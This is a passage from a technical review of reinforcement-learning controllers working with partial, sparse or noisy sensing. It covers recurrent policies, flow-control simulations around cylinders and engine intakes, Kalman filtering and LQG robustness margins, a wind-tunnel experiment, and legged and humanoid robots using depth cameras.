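*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) tested memory on Atari games with half of the frames blanked at random. A recurrent network, DRQN, received one frame at a time and did about as well as a network that received a stack of recent frames. Recurrence gave no systematic advantage in learning the games. However, when both networks trained on complete screens and encountered blank frames only in tests, DRQN lost less of its performance than the other network.

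*Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Meng, Gorbet and Kulić, 2021) added a recurrent network to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and tested it on simulated robots with velocities removed, readings missing and noise added. The version with memory clearly outperformed ordinary TD3 under these conditions, although its policies used a history of at most five steps.

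Many other studies from those years reported that recurrent policies performed poorly compared with methods designed for one kind of hidden information. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, attribute much of this to how the policies were implemented. They compared their recurrent policies with six specialised methods in 21 environments. The recurrent policies learned faster and reached better final performance in 18 of them.

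One important choice was to give the policy and the network that estimates future reward separate memories. When they shared one, the training gradients became larger and learning suffered. The length and contents of the history also mattered, and including past rewards raised the return by up to 30%. Almost no two earlier implementations were the same in these respects. If a recurrent policy failed in an older study, the cause may therefore be the training rather than the information available to the policy.

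These experiments compared policies with and without memory. Later fluid-flow experiments also compared memory with better sensors, which tests more directly whether memory can replace them.

### Sensors on the body instead of in the wake

The wake is usually the best place to measure vortices, but sensors can't be mounted in the air behind a moving lorry. In *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether pressure sensors on the rear face of a body can replace sensors in the wake. They simulated two-dimensional flow past a square body at a Reynolds number of 100, with two jets near the rear edge. They trained the controller with TQC, a variant of SAC that reduces the tendency to overestimate future rewards.

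They measured the drag reduction as a share of what a controller would achieve by removing the vortex shedding completely.

| Sensors | Policy input | Share of possible drag reduction | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 in the wake | Latest pressures and action | 102% | 325 |
| 64 on the body | Latest pressures and action | 56% | 1,235 |
| 64 on the body | Past pressures, no actions | 67% | – |
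| 64 on the body | Past pressures and actions | 97% | 715 |

The first figure exceeds 100% because the final drag was slightly below that of the calculated steady flow. With sensors on the body, a memoryless policy lost almost half of the possible benefit. A history of both pressures and actions recovered nearly all of that loss, while a history of pressures alone recovered only about a quarter. This fits the cart example, where past actions allowed the controller to correct for its own effect on the motion. Xia and colleagues also point to a delay, since the jets have acted again by the time the sensors on the body register a change in the wake.

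During the first 11 time units, the memoryless policy with sensors on the body and the policy with memory both pushed against the difference in pressure between the top and bottom of the rear face. The memoryless policy kept doing so and settled into a weaker oscillation. The policy with memory changed the timing and strength of its jets as the vortices weakened, until the pressure difference almost disappeared. Memory also mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm. Replacing TQC with SAC lowered the memoryless result from 56% to 46%, but with memory both algorithms achieved about 97%.

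The best history was 27 steps long, or about two periods of vortex shedding. A history of two steps was barely better than none, although delay embedding might suggest that far fewer than 27 would be enough, since two numbers can describe a position on the uncontrolled vortex cycle. Two steps cover only about a seventh of a cycle, and the controlled flow leaves the uncontrolled cycle anyway. Histories of 41 and 55 steps did slightly worse than 27, and 68 did clearly worse. Each step adds 66 numbers to the input, so the policy had 1,782 inputs at 27 steps and 4,488 at 68. The longer history contains everything in the shorter one, so the drop in performance must come from training.

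Xia and colleagues then removed sensors from the body and trained new policies with memory. Going from 64 sensors to 2 made no real difference. With a single sensor, the drag reduction was 19.79% smaller on average. Without control, the pressures at the two remaining positions are mirror images, so one sensor could supply both. The jets break this symmetry, so a policy with one sensor loses information about the other side.

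Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) did find a single sensor sufficient in *Dynamic feature-based deep reinforcement learning for flow control of circular cylinder*. They trained SAC policies on a cylinder's surface pressures, also at a Reynolds number of 100. Their "dynamic features" are the pressures and jet actions of the last 30 steps, scaled so that small fluctuations stand out. With four surface sensors, the policy reduced drag by 6.4% without this history and by 8% with it. A layout of 147 sensors around the cylinder and in the wake also reached 8% without history, and adding history made little difference.

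With history, the drag reduction rises from 6.4% to 8%. This is a 25% larger reduction, but the abstract describes it as 25% lower drag. The drag itself falls from 93.6% to 92% of its uncontrolled value, a difference of less than 2%. The gain in steadiness may be more important. Without memory, the standard deviation of the lift fluctuations was 0.29 with four sensors and 0.15 with 147. With history, the four-sensor policy earned a higher reward than the 147-sensor layout because it reduced these fluctuations further.

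When the controller used history, layouts of 4 to 36 surface sensors all reduced drag by about 8%, and so did a single sensor in a good position. Wang and colleagues tried 13 positions from the front of the cylinder to the back, training three times for each. Sensors towards the rear, where the vortices separate, worked best. The sensor at 90 degrees was beside a jet, which disturbed its readings.

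The good results near the rear include the rearmost point, which is on the centreline. The sensor-selection algorithm of Paris and colleagues never selected a centreline position, because a memoryless policy cannot distinguish a flow from its mirror image there. A policy with a record of past jet actions can, because the two flows give the same series of centreline pressures only if the jet actions were mirrored too. The cylinder in this simulation was also slightly off-centre, which may have helped.

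It is unclear why one sensor was enough for the cylinder but not for the square body, since the studies differ in body shape, sensor positions, learning algorithm and measure of success. Wang and colleagues also trained single-sensor policies at higher Reynolds numbers, where drag fell by 32.2% at 500 and by 46.55% at 1,000. Both reductions are relative to the uncontrolled flow, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from memory.

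More recent work suggests that a much shorter history can be enough if the controller uses it to fit a model. In *A Two-Stage, Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for Active Flow Control*, Sharma and Chakravorty (2026) control the flow past a cylinder with eight surface pressure sensors. They combine the pressures into estimates of drag and lift, then keep three steps of both estimates and the two previous actions. The resulting eight numbers replace a simulated state with 106,338 components.

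The method first plans 50 actions that bring the flow from regular vortex shedding close to its steady state. To improve the plan, it repeatedly tries small random changes to the actions, fits a linear model at each step and calculates better actions from the models. A feedback controller based on another linear model then holds the flow near the steady state. Together, the two stages reduced drag by 44%. Feedback alone reduced it by about 27% and left some vortex shedding, because a linear model fitted near the steady state poorly describes fully developed vortices.

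The fitted models also needed much less training. Sharma and Chakravorty's reported settings imply about 11,000 control steps of exploratory simulation, while Xia and colleagues needed 715 episodes, or 286,000 steps, to train their policy with memory. The comparison is rough because the flows and actuators differ. The 44% is not comparable with the 8% for the other cylinder, because the actuators differ and the controller keeps pushing strongly even after the flow has settled. Sharma and Chakravorty didn't add sensor noise. Noise would probably require a longer history or a proper filter, since three readings are few to average over.

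### A filter for a chaotic system

Vortex shedding at low speed is regular, which makes the missing information fairly predictable. Chaotic systems are harder to estimate because small errors grow. *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning* studies the control of one such system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which models flame fronts and thin liquid films in one dimension. Its full state is the velocity at 64 points around a loop. The controller must use eight actuators to bring the system to rest.

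The researchers first trained memoryless policies with DDPG, another standard algorithm for continuous actions. With exact readings, these policies failed when they had fewer than eight sensors. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling criterion, which requires two samples per wavelength, also gives eight sensors for the system's four strongest waves. But the researchers caution that meeting the criterion does not guarantee that the sensors provide enough information. The criterion concerns the shape of a chosen set of waves at one moment. In a chaotic system, shorter and weaker waves affect the strong ones, so the number of sensors required depends on how many independent quantities govern the long-term motion. Policies also learned more slowly when the sensors were not at the same positions as the actuators, although this change does not affect the sampling criterion.

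Noise of 10% made training fail even with all 64 sensors, but for a different reason. DDPG learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. Noisy readings therefore corrupt both the input to the value estimate and the target it is trained to match, and at 10% noise the estimates diverged.

The researchers then put an ensemble Kalman filter between the sensors and the policy. It runs 50 copies of a model from slightly different starting states, all with the same actions. When readings arrive, the filter uses the differences between the copies to correct the estimates at points that have no sensor. For example, if the copies with a high velocity at a sensor tend to have a low velocity halfway to the next sensor, a high reading lowers the estimate at the halfway point. The policy receives the average of the 50 copies as if it were the true state, so the learning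 algorithm needs no changes.

With this filter, three sensors with 10% noise, read only at every tenth step, gave returns comparable to those of a memoryless policy with 64 exact sensors. The sampling criterion requires far more than three sensors, but the filter can work with fewer because it combines readings from many moments. The 64-sensor layout contains at least as much information as three sensors with the same noise, so a lack of information can't explain why the memoryless policies failed at 10% noise. The cause must be the absence of memory, the training, or both.

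The model inside the filter could be quite crude. One version used the correct equation but kept only 16 of the 64 wave components. Another used an *echo state network* that learned from simulations with random actions. An echo state network is a recurrent network with fixed random internal connections, so only the output weights need to be fitted, by linear regression. The learned model's predictions were wrong by about 3% over about 500 steps, the time in which the system's chaos makes small errors grow substantially. It also stabilised the system with three sensors.

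As the policy improved, it calmed the system and brought it into states missing from the training data, where the network's predictions got worse. The filter compensated by correcting the predictions with new readings. More chaotic versions of the equation required more sensors and actuators, and the most chaotic one also needed 200 copies of the model.

The result has three qualifications. The learned model needed recordings of the full state for training, so the missing sensors had to exist at that stage, at least in simulation. Work on humanoid robots also uses a simulator's exact state to train networks that clean up noisy histories. The noise was also proportional to the largest current reading, so it shrank as the system came to rest, whereas many real sensors have a fixed noise floor. Finally, the comparison was with policies that had no memory, and giving them a stack of past readings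 and actions might have recovered much of the performance without a model.

### When the model behind the memory is wrong

A policy with memory depends on how the system behaves over time, so a change in that behaviour can harm it more than a policy with better sensors. Xia and colleagues trained their policies at a Reynolds number of 100 and tested them at 150. The memoryless policy with wake sensors still achieved 74% of the possible drag reduction, while the policy with body sensors and memory, which had almost matched it at 100, achieved only 42%. Further training at 150 raised the memoryless policy to 88% after 390 episodes and the policy with memory to 78% after 1,105.

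Control theorists have known of a more extreme version of this problem since the 1970s. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the optimal controller with exact readings of the full state has a guaranteed stability margin. With one actuator, the loop stays stable at any actuator strength above half the assumed value. If the controller acts on a Kalman filter's estimate instead, the combination is still optimal for the assumed model, but John Doyle proved in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) that it has no guaranteed margin.

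His counterexample has only two state variables,

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u,$$

and one noisy sensor, which measures $x_1$. The controller assumes that the actuator's strength $m$ is 1. Its optimal action is $-f$ times the sum of the two estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the error in its prediction of $x_1$. The loop can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

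With $f = d = 10$, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong or more than 8% too weak. If the controller had exact readings of both variables and used the same $f$, the system would be stable for any $m$ above 0.2. The gain $f$ rises when the designer penalises deviations more heavily, and $d$ rises when disturbances are larger relative to the sensor noise. Raising both can make the upper margin arbitrarily small.

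The instability arises because the filter predicts the effect of each action using the wrong actuator strength. It attributes the resulting error to a change in the state, and the controller reacts to a deviation that isn't there. A learned policy that acts on a filter's estimate can have the same problem, and so can a recurrent policy that has learned to predict the effects of its actions. A high return in an accurate simulator can't rule out this fragility, although Doyle's proof doesn't show that any particular learned controller has it. Engineers can test for it by running the policy and its estimator together while varying the actuators' strength and delay.

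## What do fluid-flow experiments show?

Much of the evidence on sparse and noisy sensing comes from fluid flow, where a controller observes only a very small part of the state. The cylinder simulation of Paris and colleagues has 25,200 mesh points, each with a density, an energy and two components of momentum, so its state consists of about 100,000 numbers. The standard policy reads 12 pressures. On a real vehicle, engineers can usually put sensors only on the surface. In simulation, researchers can isolate the effect of noise by running the same flow with exact readings and again with noise of a known size. All the studies in this section are simulations except the last, which took place in a wind tunnel.

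### Noise five times larger than the signal

Paris and colleagues trained a PPO-CMA policy on exact pressures from 12 sensors in the wake, then added Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise was $\sigma$ times the average pressure across the sensors, with pressure measured relative to that of the incoming air.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Drag reduction | Signal-to-noise ratio of readings | Signal-to-noise ratio of actions |
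|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.4% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 18.1% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 17.8% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 14.2% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 13.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The ratios describe the period after the policy has calmed the flow, when the pressures vary by only about 2% of their average. Noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ is then more than five times larger than the useful signal, but it lowered the drag reduction by only 0.6 percentage points. The ratios were probably better at the start of each run, when the vortices were at full strength, the pressures varied more, and the policy needed its largest actions.

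Paris and colleagues attribute the tolerance to feedback. A wrong action disturbs the flow slightly, the next readings reflect the disturbance, and the policy corrects it before errors can build up. The errors are also independent from one measurement to the next, which they say may help.

They calculated how strongly the flow near its steady state amplifies disturbances of different frequencies, and found that it responds only to dimensionless frequencies below about 0.15, with a peak at 0.12. The policy chooses a new action every 0.25 time units, so independent errors spread the noise in the jets over frequencies up to about 2. Only about 7.5% of the noise power falls in the range that affects the flow. A sensor error that oscillated at a frequency of 0.12 would put all its power in that range. The results in the table are therefore good evidence about white noise, but slower errors of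 the same size could do much more harm.

The actions also became noisy more slowly than the readings did. As $\sigma$ rose from 0.05 to 1, the noise in the readings grew twentyfold, while the signal-to-noise ratio of the actions fell by a factor of less than six. Saturation is a likely reason, since the jets have a maximum strength and larger errors can't push them past it.

Paris and colleagues also trained batches of 20 policies at different noise levels. To their surprise, the policies trained without noise were slightly more robust than the others. They conclude that training for this flow does not need to include measurement noise.

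The policy also tolerated changes in the flow. Though trained only at a Reynolds number of 120, it performed nearly as well as policies trained specifically for other values between 100 and 216. It did somewhat worse at the higher values, possibly because the sensors covered less of the region of recirculating flow. That region gets longer as the Reynolds number rises, so the fixed sensor layout spanned 75% of it at 100 but only 55% at 216.

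### Two useful probes out of eleven

In *Machine learning flow control with few sensor feedback and measurement noise*, Castellanos, Cornejo Maceda and colleagues (2022) included noise in both training and tests. They simulated a cylinder in a channel at a Reynolds number of 100, with two jets and either 5 or 11 probes, each measuring both components of velocity. The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10% of the speed of the incoming flow.

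Castellanos and colleagues compared PPO with genetic programming, which searches for a formula instead of training a network. The search starts with 100 random formulas, then combines and alters the best ones over 15 generations. Both methods used 1,500 simulations. The PPO policy received only the current readings, while the formulas could also use readings from a quarter, a half and three quarters of a shedding period earlier. They tested each finished controller from 55 starting points in the vortex cycle. The table gives the average drag reduction, calculated from their drag coefficients, and the standard deviation of the jet flow in units of $10^{-4}$.

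| Probes | Noise | PPO: drag reduction | PPO: jet variation | Genetic program: drag reduction | Genetic program: jet variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 3.8% | 5.7 | 4.4% | 10.2 |
| 11 | 0% | 7.7% | 6.5 | 7.9% | 20.3 |
| 11 | 1% | 7.6% | 6.4 | 8.1% | 12.9 |
| 11 | 5% | 7.6% | 8.8 | 6.5% | 24.4 |
| 11 | 10% | 7.0% | 10.4 | 6.9% | 12.2 |

For PPO, 10% noise reduced the benefit by less than a tenth but made the jets vary about 60% more. Lift also fluctuated more as the noise increased, while drag stayed fairly steady. Lift responds directly to the jets, whereas drag depends on the shape of the whole wake, which changes more slowly. Measuring only drag would therefore miss much of the effect of noise.

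The genetic program's results are less regular. It did better with 1% noise than with none, and worse with 5% than with 10%. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of about a percentage point are probably due to chance in the search. The PPO results may vary by a similar amount, and the loss of 0.7 points at 10% noise is within that range.

Reducing the number of probes from 11 to 5 had a much larger effect than any of the noise levels. It halved the benefit of PPO and made the outcome depend more on the starting point. The number of probes may not be the main reason, however. With 11 probes and 5% noise, the genetic program found the formula

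$$\tanh(\tanh v_6) + v_2,$$

where $v_6$ and $v_2$ are the crosswise velocities at two of the probes. This formula uses only two current readings, both noisy, and still reduced drag by 6.5%. Neither method did as well with five exact probes. The five-probe layout probably lacked a good position, although the searches may also have missed better controllers for it.

Castellanos and colleagues note that PPO performed worse in an earlier study with 151 probes than in theirs with 11. They suggest that so many inputs need a larger network and more training.

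They also consider why PPO coped better with noise than the genetic program did. They suggest, among other reasons, that the simulation smooths PPO's actions. At each simulation step, the jets move a tenth of the way from their current setting to the commanded one. But PPO holds each command for 50 steps, by which time the jets have moved 99.5% of the way to it, so nearly all of any error in the command reaches them. The genetic program's formulas give a new command at every step. If their noise is also new at every step, smoothing reduces its effect on the jets to about 23%, so it should help the genetic program more than PPO. Averaging across sensors is a more plausible explanation, because PPO's network can combine 22 readings, while the formulas for 11 probes used only two or three of them.

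### Preventing engine unstart with noisy readings

Noise gradually reduces the benefit of controlling a cylinder's wake. But in the Mach 5 engine intake studied by Mondal and Jagtap, a bad action could in principle cause a sudden failure. They trained a SAC policy with 40% of the exit area blocked, which raises the pressure behind the intake and pushes the shock waves forward. Every 20 microseconds, the policy sets the strength and angle of one group of blowing jets and the strength of two groups of suction jets.

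They then tested the policy with 30% and 50% of the exit blocked, without further training. With half the exit blocked and no control, unstart begins in less than a millisecond, or fewer than 50 control steps. The policy prevented unstart in every test, and it also kept the flow steady when it had exact readings from 100 sensors. With proportional noise in the readings, the pressures and the mass flow through the exit oscillated, more at 10% noise than at 5%, and the oscillations were worst at the higher blockage.

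Noise may have disturbed the flow without causing unstart because the pressure changes that accompany unstart are much larger than the sensor errors. When the shock waves move past a sensor, the pressure there jumps. In a run with another algorithm, TD3, the intake unstarted briefly and one reading exceeded 100 times the pressure of the incoming air. An error of 10% can't hide a jump that large, but it can easily hide a small movement of the shock waves or look like one. The policy could therefore still recognise the approach of unstart while constantly reacting to movements that hadn't happened.

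Mondal and Jagtap trained a second policy on 15 of the 100 sensors, which they chose by applying the SVD and QR method to recordings of the uncontrolled intake. The policy prevented unstart at both new blockages with 10% noise. With 50% blockage and 10% noise, it also prevented unstart at Reynolds numbers of 10 million and 15 million, two and three times the training value. The pressure at one monitoring point oscillated more than during training. Like Paris and colleagues, Mondal and Jagtap think that scaling the readings to the incoming flow helped the policy work in new conditions, because similar flow patterns then produce similar inputs.

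It is not entirely clear whether these policies were trained with noise. Mondal and Jagtap describe adding noise only when they ran the finished policy, but in their discussion they credit part of the robustness to noise injected during training. If the discussion is right, the tests measure how much training with noise helps, rather than how well a policy trained on clean data tolerates it. They more likely added noise only at deployment, because their description of the experiment is more specific than their discussion.

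### Did fewer sensors make the controller steadier?

With 10% noise, the 15-sensor policy's actions were less scattered than the 100-sensor policy's, and the mass flow was steadier. Mondal and Jagtap attribute this to its fewer noisy inputs, but the earlier calculation showed that having fewer inputs reduces action noise only for some patterns of sensitivity to those inputs.

Mondal and Jagtap don't report the sensitivities of either policy, and the policies differed in more than their number of sensors. They were trained separately, and training is random enough that even two policies with the same sensors can respond differently to noise. The 15 selected sensors are also concentrated near the exit of the intake, where the pressure is high and the strongest changes occur. Proportional noise is larger there, but the useful signal is probably larger too, so the selected sensors may have a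 better average signal-to-noise ratio than the full set of 100.

In the tests without noise, however, the 15-sensor policy produced more scattered actions and stronger pressure oscillations than the 100-sensor policy at 40% blockage. Mondal and Jagtap recorded the actions during training, when SAC varies them by design, which may explain some of the scatter. But the oscillations suggest that 15 sensors locate the shock waves less precisely than 100 do. Using fewer sensors may therefore have made the policy less precise as well as less sensitive to noise.

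In the cylinder flow, Castellanos and colleagues found noise harder to filter out with 5 probes than with 11, although they give no figures for their noise tests with 5. A useful test would train several policies for each number of sensors and feed them all the same noisy recording. If every 15-sensor policy produced steadier actions than every 100-sensor policy, chance in training would no longer be a good explanation for the difference. Choosing the 15 sensors at random in some of the runs would separate the effect of their number from that of their positions.

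### Sixteen probes reduced to one

When a controller performs worse with fewer sensors, the cause can be missing information or poor training. Comparing reinforcement learning with a different search method can help separate the two. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) makes this comparison for Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the circulation in a layer of fluid heated from below. The controller acts through a row of blocks along the bottom.

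The alternative to reinforcement learning is a coding agent, a language model that writes programs, runs them and revises them based on the results. It may write only explicit control laws, with no neural networks, and it gets the same simulation budget as the learning algorithm, which was 200,000 control steps in this test.

Each probe measures temperature and two components of velocity, and the controller receives the last four readings of each, so one probe supplies 12 numbers. Garnier and colleagues reduced the number of probes from 16 to 12, 8, 4 and finally 1, which cut the observation from 192 numbers to 12. Policies trained with TD3 got gradually worse as the number of probes fell, then much worse with a single probe. The coding agent's control laws performed almost as well with 4 probes as with 16, and their performance dropped sharply only with one.

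Four probes must therefore supply enough information for good control, and TD3's gradual decline above that number probably comes from training. But the rules let the agent's explicit laws keep their own memory and use past rewards. A reward can carry information about the flow that the probes miss, and a TD3 policy doesn't normally receive rewards as input. If the agent's laws relied on rewards, four probes alone might not be enough. The test also used no added noise.

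Extra information didn't help the coding agent much either. In a cylinder task, Garnier and colleagues let it use quantities computed from the whole simulated flow, such as the strength of the wake and the asymmetry of the pressure. Its best law using these quantities scored −0.33, versus −0.12 for a law based on the ordinary sensors (higher is better). The extra quantities gave the agent more possibilities to search through, most of which didn't improve the result.

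The same cylinder task showed that short tests can miss instability. Garnier and colleagues normally ran it for 80 control steps, but they tested the finished controllers for 400. The PPO policy began to lose stability soon after step 80, while a SAC policy and the explicit law remained stable throughout. The PPO policy lost stability without added noise, and a noise test of only 80 steps would have missed this weakness.

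### A control law fitted to measured effects

*Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* also begins with a simple control law, but obtains it by measuring the effects of actions. One of its test systems is a cylinder that rotates to control its wake. For a recorded flow state, the method runs the simulation twice, once with a slightly higher action and once with a slightly lower one. The difference between the two results, divided by the difference between the two actions, gives the rate at which the action affects the objective, such as drag. Repeating this for many states shows which direction of change in the action would improve control in each one. The method then fits a law with a few parameters to those directions.

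A learned model of the flow can supply the same rates with less computation, but they are useful only if accurate. One model's predictions of the objective correlated at 0.9996 with the simulation, but its predictions of an action's effect correlated at only 0.459. The method therefore checks the model's rates against the simulation before using them. It then trains a neural policy that starts from the fitted law and is penalized for moving too far from it. Across four test systems, the resulting controllers matched or outperformed a standard learned policy while using 3 to 156 times fewer steps of the full simulation.

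Noise of up to 59% of the lift signal's standard deviation reduced the cylinder controller's benefit by only about a twentieth. But even at the highest noise level, the signal-to-noise ratio was roughly ten times the 0.18 at which Paris and colleagues' policy lost a similarly small share of its benefit, though the two studies measure the size of the signal somewhat differently.

The controller's single input may also have helped, because it rules out the large weights that cancel each other out and can amplify noise when many sensors overlap.

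### Learning in a wind tunnel

In a simulation, researchers can corrupt the sensor readings and still train with an exact reward. Castellanos and colleagues did this by calculating the reward from noise-free drag and lift. In a physical experiment, the reward usually comes from imperfect sensors too.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026) trained a PPO policy directly in a wind tunnel. Air flows at 20 m/s over a ramp that slopes down at 20 degrees. Partway down, the flow separates from the surface and some of it runs backwards. Three jets near the top can blow compressed air along the ramp to keep the flow attached. Every 6 milliseconds, the policy sets all three to open or closed together.

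The policy's only input is the voltage from one sensor on the ramp, which measures the friction of the air on the surface. A positive voltage means that the air there is moving forwards. The reward after each action is +1 if the next voltage is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. The experiment shows that a policy can learn from such readings. It can't show how much sensor noise reduces performance, because the turbulence itself makes the readings fluctuate and there are no exact readings to compare them with.

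The method of assigning credit to actions during training made a large difference. The usual method adds up all later rewards, discounted here by a factor of 0.995 per step. Avdiiv and colleagues compared this with a version that adds only the next four rewards, covering 24 milliseconds, because the flow responds to the jets in about that time. The short version settled on a stable pattern within about 20 episodes, or two minutes of wind-tunnel operation. With the usual method, the share of time that the jets were open still varied considerably after 500 episodes. To test repeatability, they ran each version twice more for 100 episodes.

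The short version may learn faster because its sum of rewards varies less by chance. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the others. The sum of four rewards has a standard deviation of 2, while the usual method's discounted sum over a long run has a standard deviation of about 10. If an action affects only the first few rewards, the usual method adds five times as much random variation to the same effect. Real turbulence is correlated over time, so the ratio will differ.

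The final policy kept the air at the sensor moving forwards about 53% of the time. Without using a sensor, ordinary periodic pulses achieved about 40%, and pulses with optimised timing about 51%. The learned policy also favoured short bursts with long pauses, so most of its advantage over ordinary pulses may come from that pattern. The result for optimised pulses suggests that responding to the sensor added only about two percentage points.

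The same sensor supplied the policy's input, its reward and the measure of success. If its voltage had a constant positive offset, some backward flow would count as forward flow in all three. The policy could then learn to accept that flow and still score well. Checking the result against the other five friction sensors on and below the ramp would help detect such an error.

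## What do experiments on robots and other machines show?

In the wind tunnel, well-timed pulses that used no sensor did almost as well as the learned policy. Walking is also rhythmic, so a robot may walk fairly well without using its sensors much. But if the same robot has to cross a gap, it needs to know where the gap is, and often only one of its sensors can detect it.

### Walking to a fixed rhythm

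Raffin and colleagues compared learned policies with a controller that moves every joint in a fixed rhythm. The desired position of joint $i$ at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the size of the movement, $b_i$ is its centre and $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed during half of the cycle and at another during the other half, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. A search algorithm chooses these numbers, about a dozen per robot, by trying many combinations and keeping those with high returns. No sensor reading changes the rhythm.

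The table gives the average returns in simulation with perfect sensors. SAC results are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | SAC | Fixed rhythm | Fixed rhythm, three times the search budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
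| Swimmer (no legs) | 240 | 356 | 357 |

SAC scored at least twice as high as the fixed rhythm on every task with legs, but scored lower in swimming. Sensing explains only part of SAC's advantage, because a longer search raised the rhythm's scores on the legged tasks by about two-thirds, and a sine wave can't produce every useful movement even with ideal timing.

SAC's advantage shrank quickly in the tests described earlier, where Raffin and colleagues corrupted one observed value that the task hardly needed. PPO and a simple method that trains linear policies held up best among the learned controllers, but they also did worse than they had without the corruption. The fixed rhythm was unaffected because it never used that value.

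Raffin and colleagues also pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons in a random direction at about 5% of steps, or roughly 50 times per run. The fixed rhythm did worse under these pushes because recovering from a push requires some measurement of its effect, and the rhythm continues unchanged even if the robot is tipping over.

The rhythm controller also depends on more sensing than its description suggests, because a separate low-level controller uses each joint's measured position and speed to turn the desired joint positions into motor torques. Raffin and colleagues treat this low-level controller as part of the simulated robot and did not add noise to its measurements. Their experiment therefore shows that the gaits don't depend on the corrupted number, but it doesn't show that a robot could walk if its joint sensors failed.

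### Scattered gaps and blind spots

A fixed rhythm is little use to a robot that has to step from stone to stone. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for such terrain in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*. One of their robots, the quadruped ANYmal-D, can climb obstacles up to a metre high. Its two front depth cameras measure the distance to the ground and obstacles. A small neural network estimates ground heights from each depth image, with an uncertainty for each height, and a program merges these estimates into a map that the policy uses.

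When a new estimate disagrees with the stored height, the program picks one of them at random. The probability of picking the new one is

$$p = \frac{1/\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + 1/\sigma_{\text{old}}^2},$$

so more certain estimates usually win. The program never treats the new variance as less than half of the old one, which limits $p$ to two-thirds however confident the network is. Wrong heights also tend not to last. If a false depth point puts a wrong height in the map, and every later image gives a correct estimate with the same uncertainty, the error has only about a 3% chance of surviving five images.

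During training, Zhang and colleagues removed 15% of the depth points and replaced 2% with false ones. They then tested the policy in simulation with higher proportions of missing and false points. The success rate did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. They suggest that missing points increase the uncertainty in the map, which makes the policy move more cautiously, but they don't measure this caution directly.

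The map's memory probably helps as well, because random gaps fill up quickly as long as the robot sees the same place more than once. If each square of the map would normally receive one depth point per image, and half of all points disappear at random, the chance that a square receives none in ten images is less than 0.1%.

Turning off the upper front camera removes the same part of the view from every image. The robot still did well on most terrains without retraining, but it struggled to climb the high obstacles in two of the test courses. The remaining camera probably could not see enough of these obstacles from below, and the robot cannot determine the height of a surface that no camera has seen by using memory or being cautious.

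Another test suggests that the location of a gap matters more than the number of missing points. Zhang and colleagues connected an earlier policy to a conventional mapping program in a simulation with no sensor noise and exact position data for the robot. The robot failed to climb onto a box because the box blocked part of the camera's view, leaving gaps absent from the policy's training data.

Guessing what is in such gaps can be worse than marking them as unknown. On one unfamiliar course, a recurrent mapping network predicted solid floor beneath the robot's feet where there was none, and the robot misstepped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to the climbing courses used in training, where the ground in front of the obstacle was nearly flat. The same policy design did worse on unfamiliar terrain when it was not given the map's uncertainty values.

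Zhang and colleagues removed the robot's velocity estimates from the real robot's policy inputs because they were noisy and delayed, although the robot estimates its position well enough to build a map. The policy instead uses the last 20 readings of joint positions, joint speeds and body rotation, together with its past actions.

### When the camera gives the only warning

How much a camera matters also depends on what the robot can learn by touch. *CAP* (2026) tests this with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with a single forward-facing depth camera. One neural network summarises a depth image and readings from the joints and body ten times a second. It is trained in simulation to reconstruct the clean image from a corrupted one. Another network summarises recent joint and body readings alone, 50 times a second. The policy always receives both summaries.

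The researchers tested the controller on simulated stairs, platforms, gaps and hurdles. They added random noise, invalid pixels, blocked areas and lost frames at a severity of 7 to 9 out of 10. If the severity scale is linear, about half the pixels were invalid at any moment. They compared the controller with three alternatives and with a version trained on milder noise. The average success rates are below.

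| Controller | Clean images | Corrupted images | Worst terrain with corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses depth images directly | 91.3% | 47.6% | Gap, 1.7% |
| Reconstructs the terrain's height | 97.9% | 88.4% | Hurdle, 76.8% |
| Ignores the camera when images look bad | 93.6% | 20.1% | Platform, gap and hurdle, 0% |
| CAP, trained on milder noise | 99.6% | 89.2% | Hurdle, 85.1% |
| CAP | 99.6% | 97.9% | Platform and hurdle, 97.2% |

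The first two alternatives trained on the same range of corruption as CAP, so training on bad images did not by itself prevent their losses. The controller that ignores bad images succeeded in 80.6% of runs on stairs but failed every run on the other terrains. Even a badly corrupted image can show roughly where a platform begins, and this controller discards that information.

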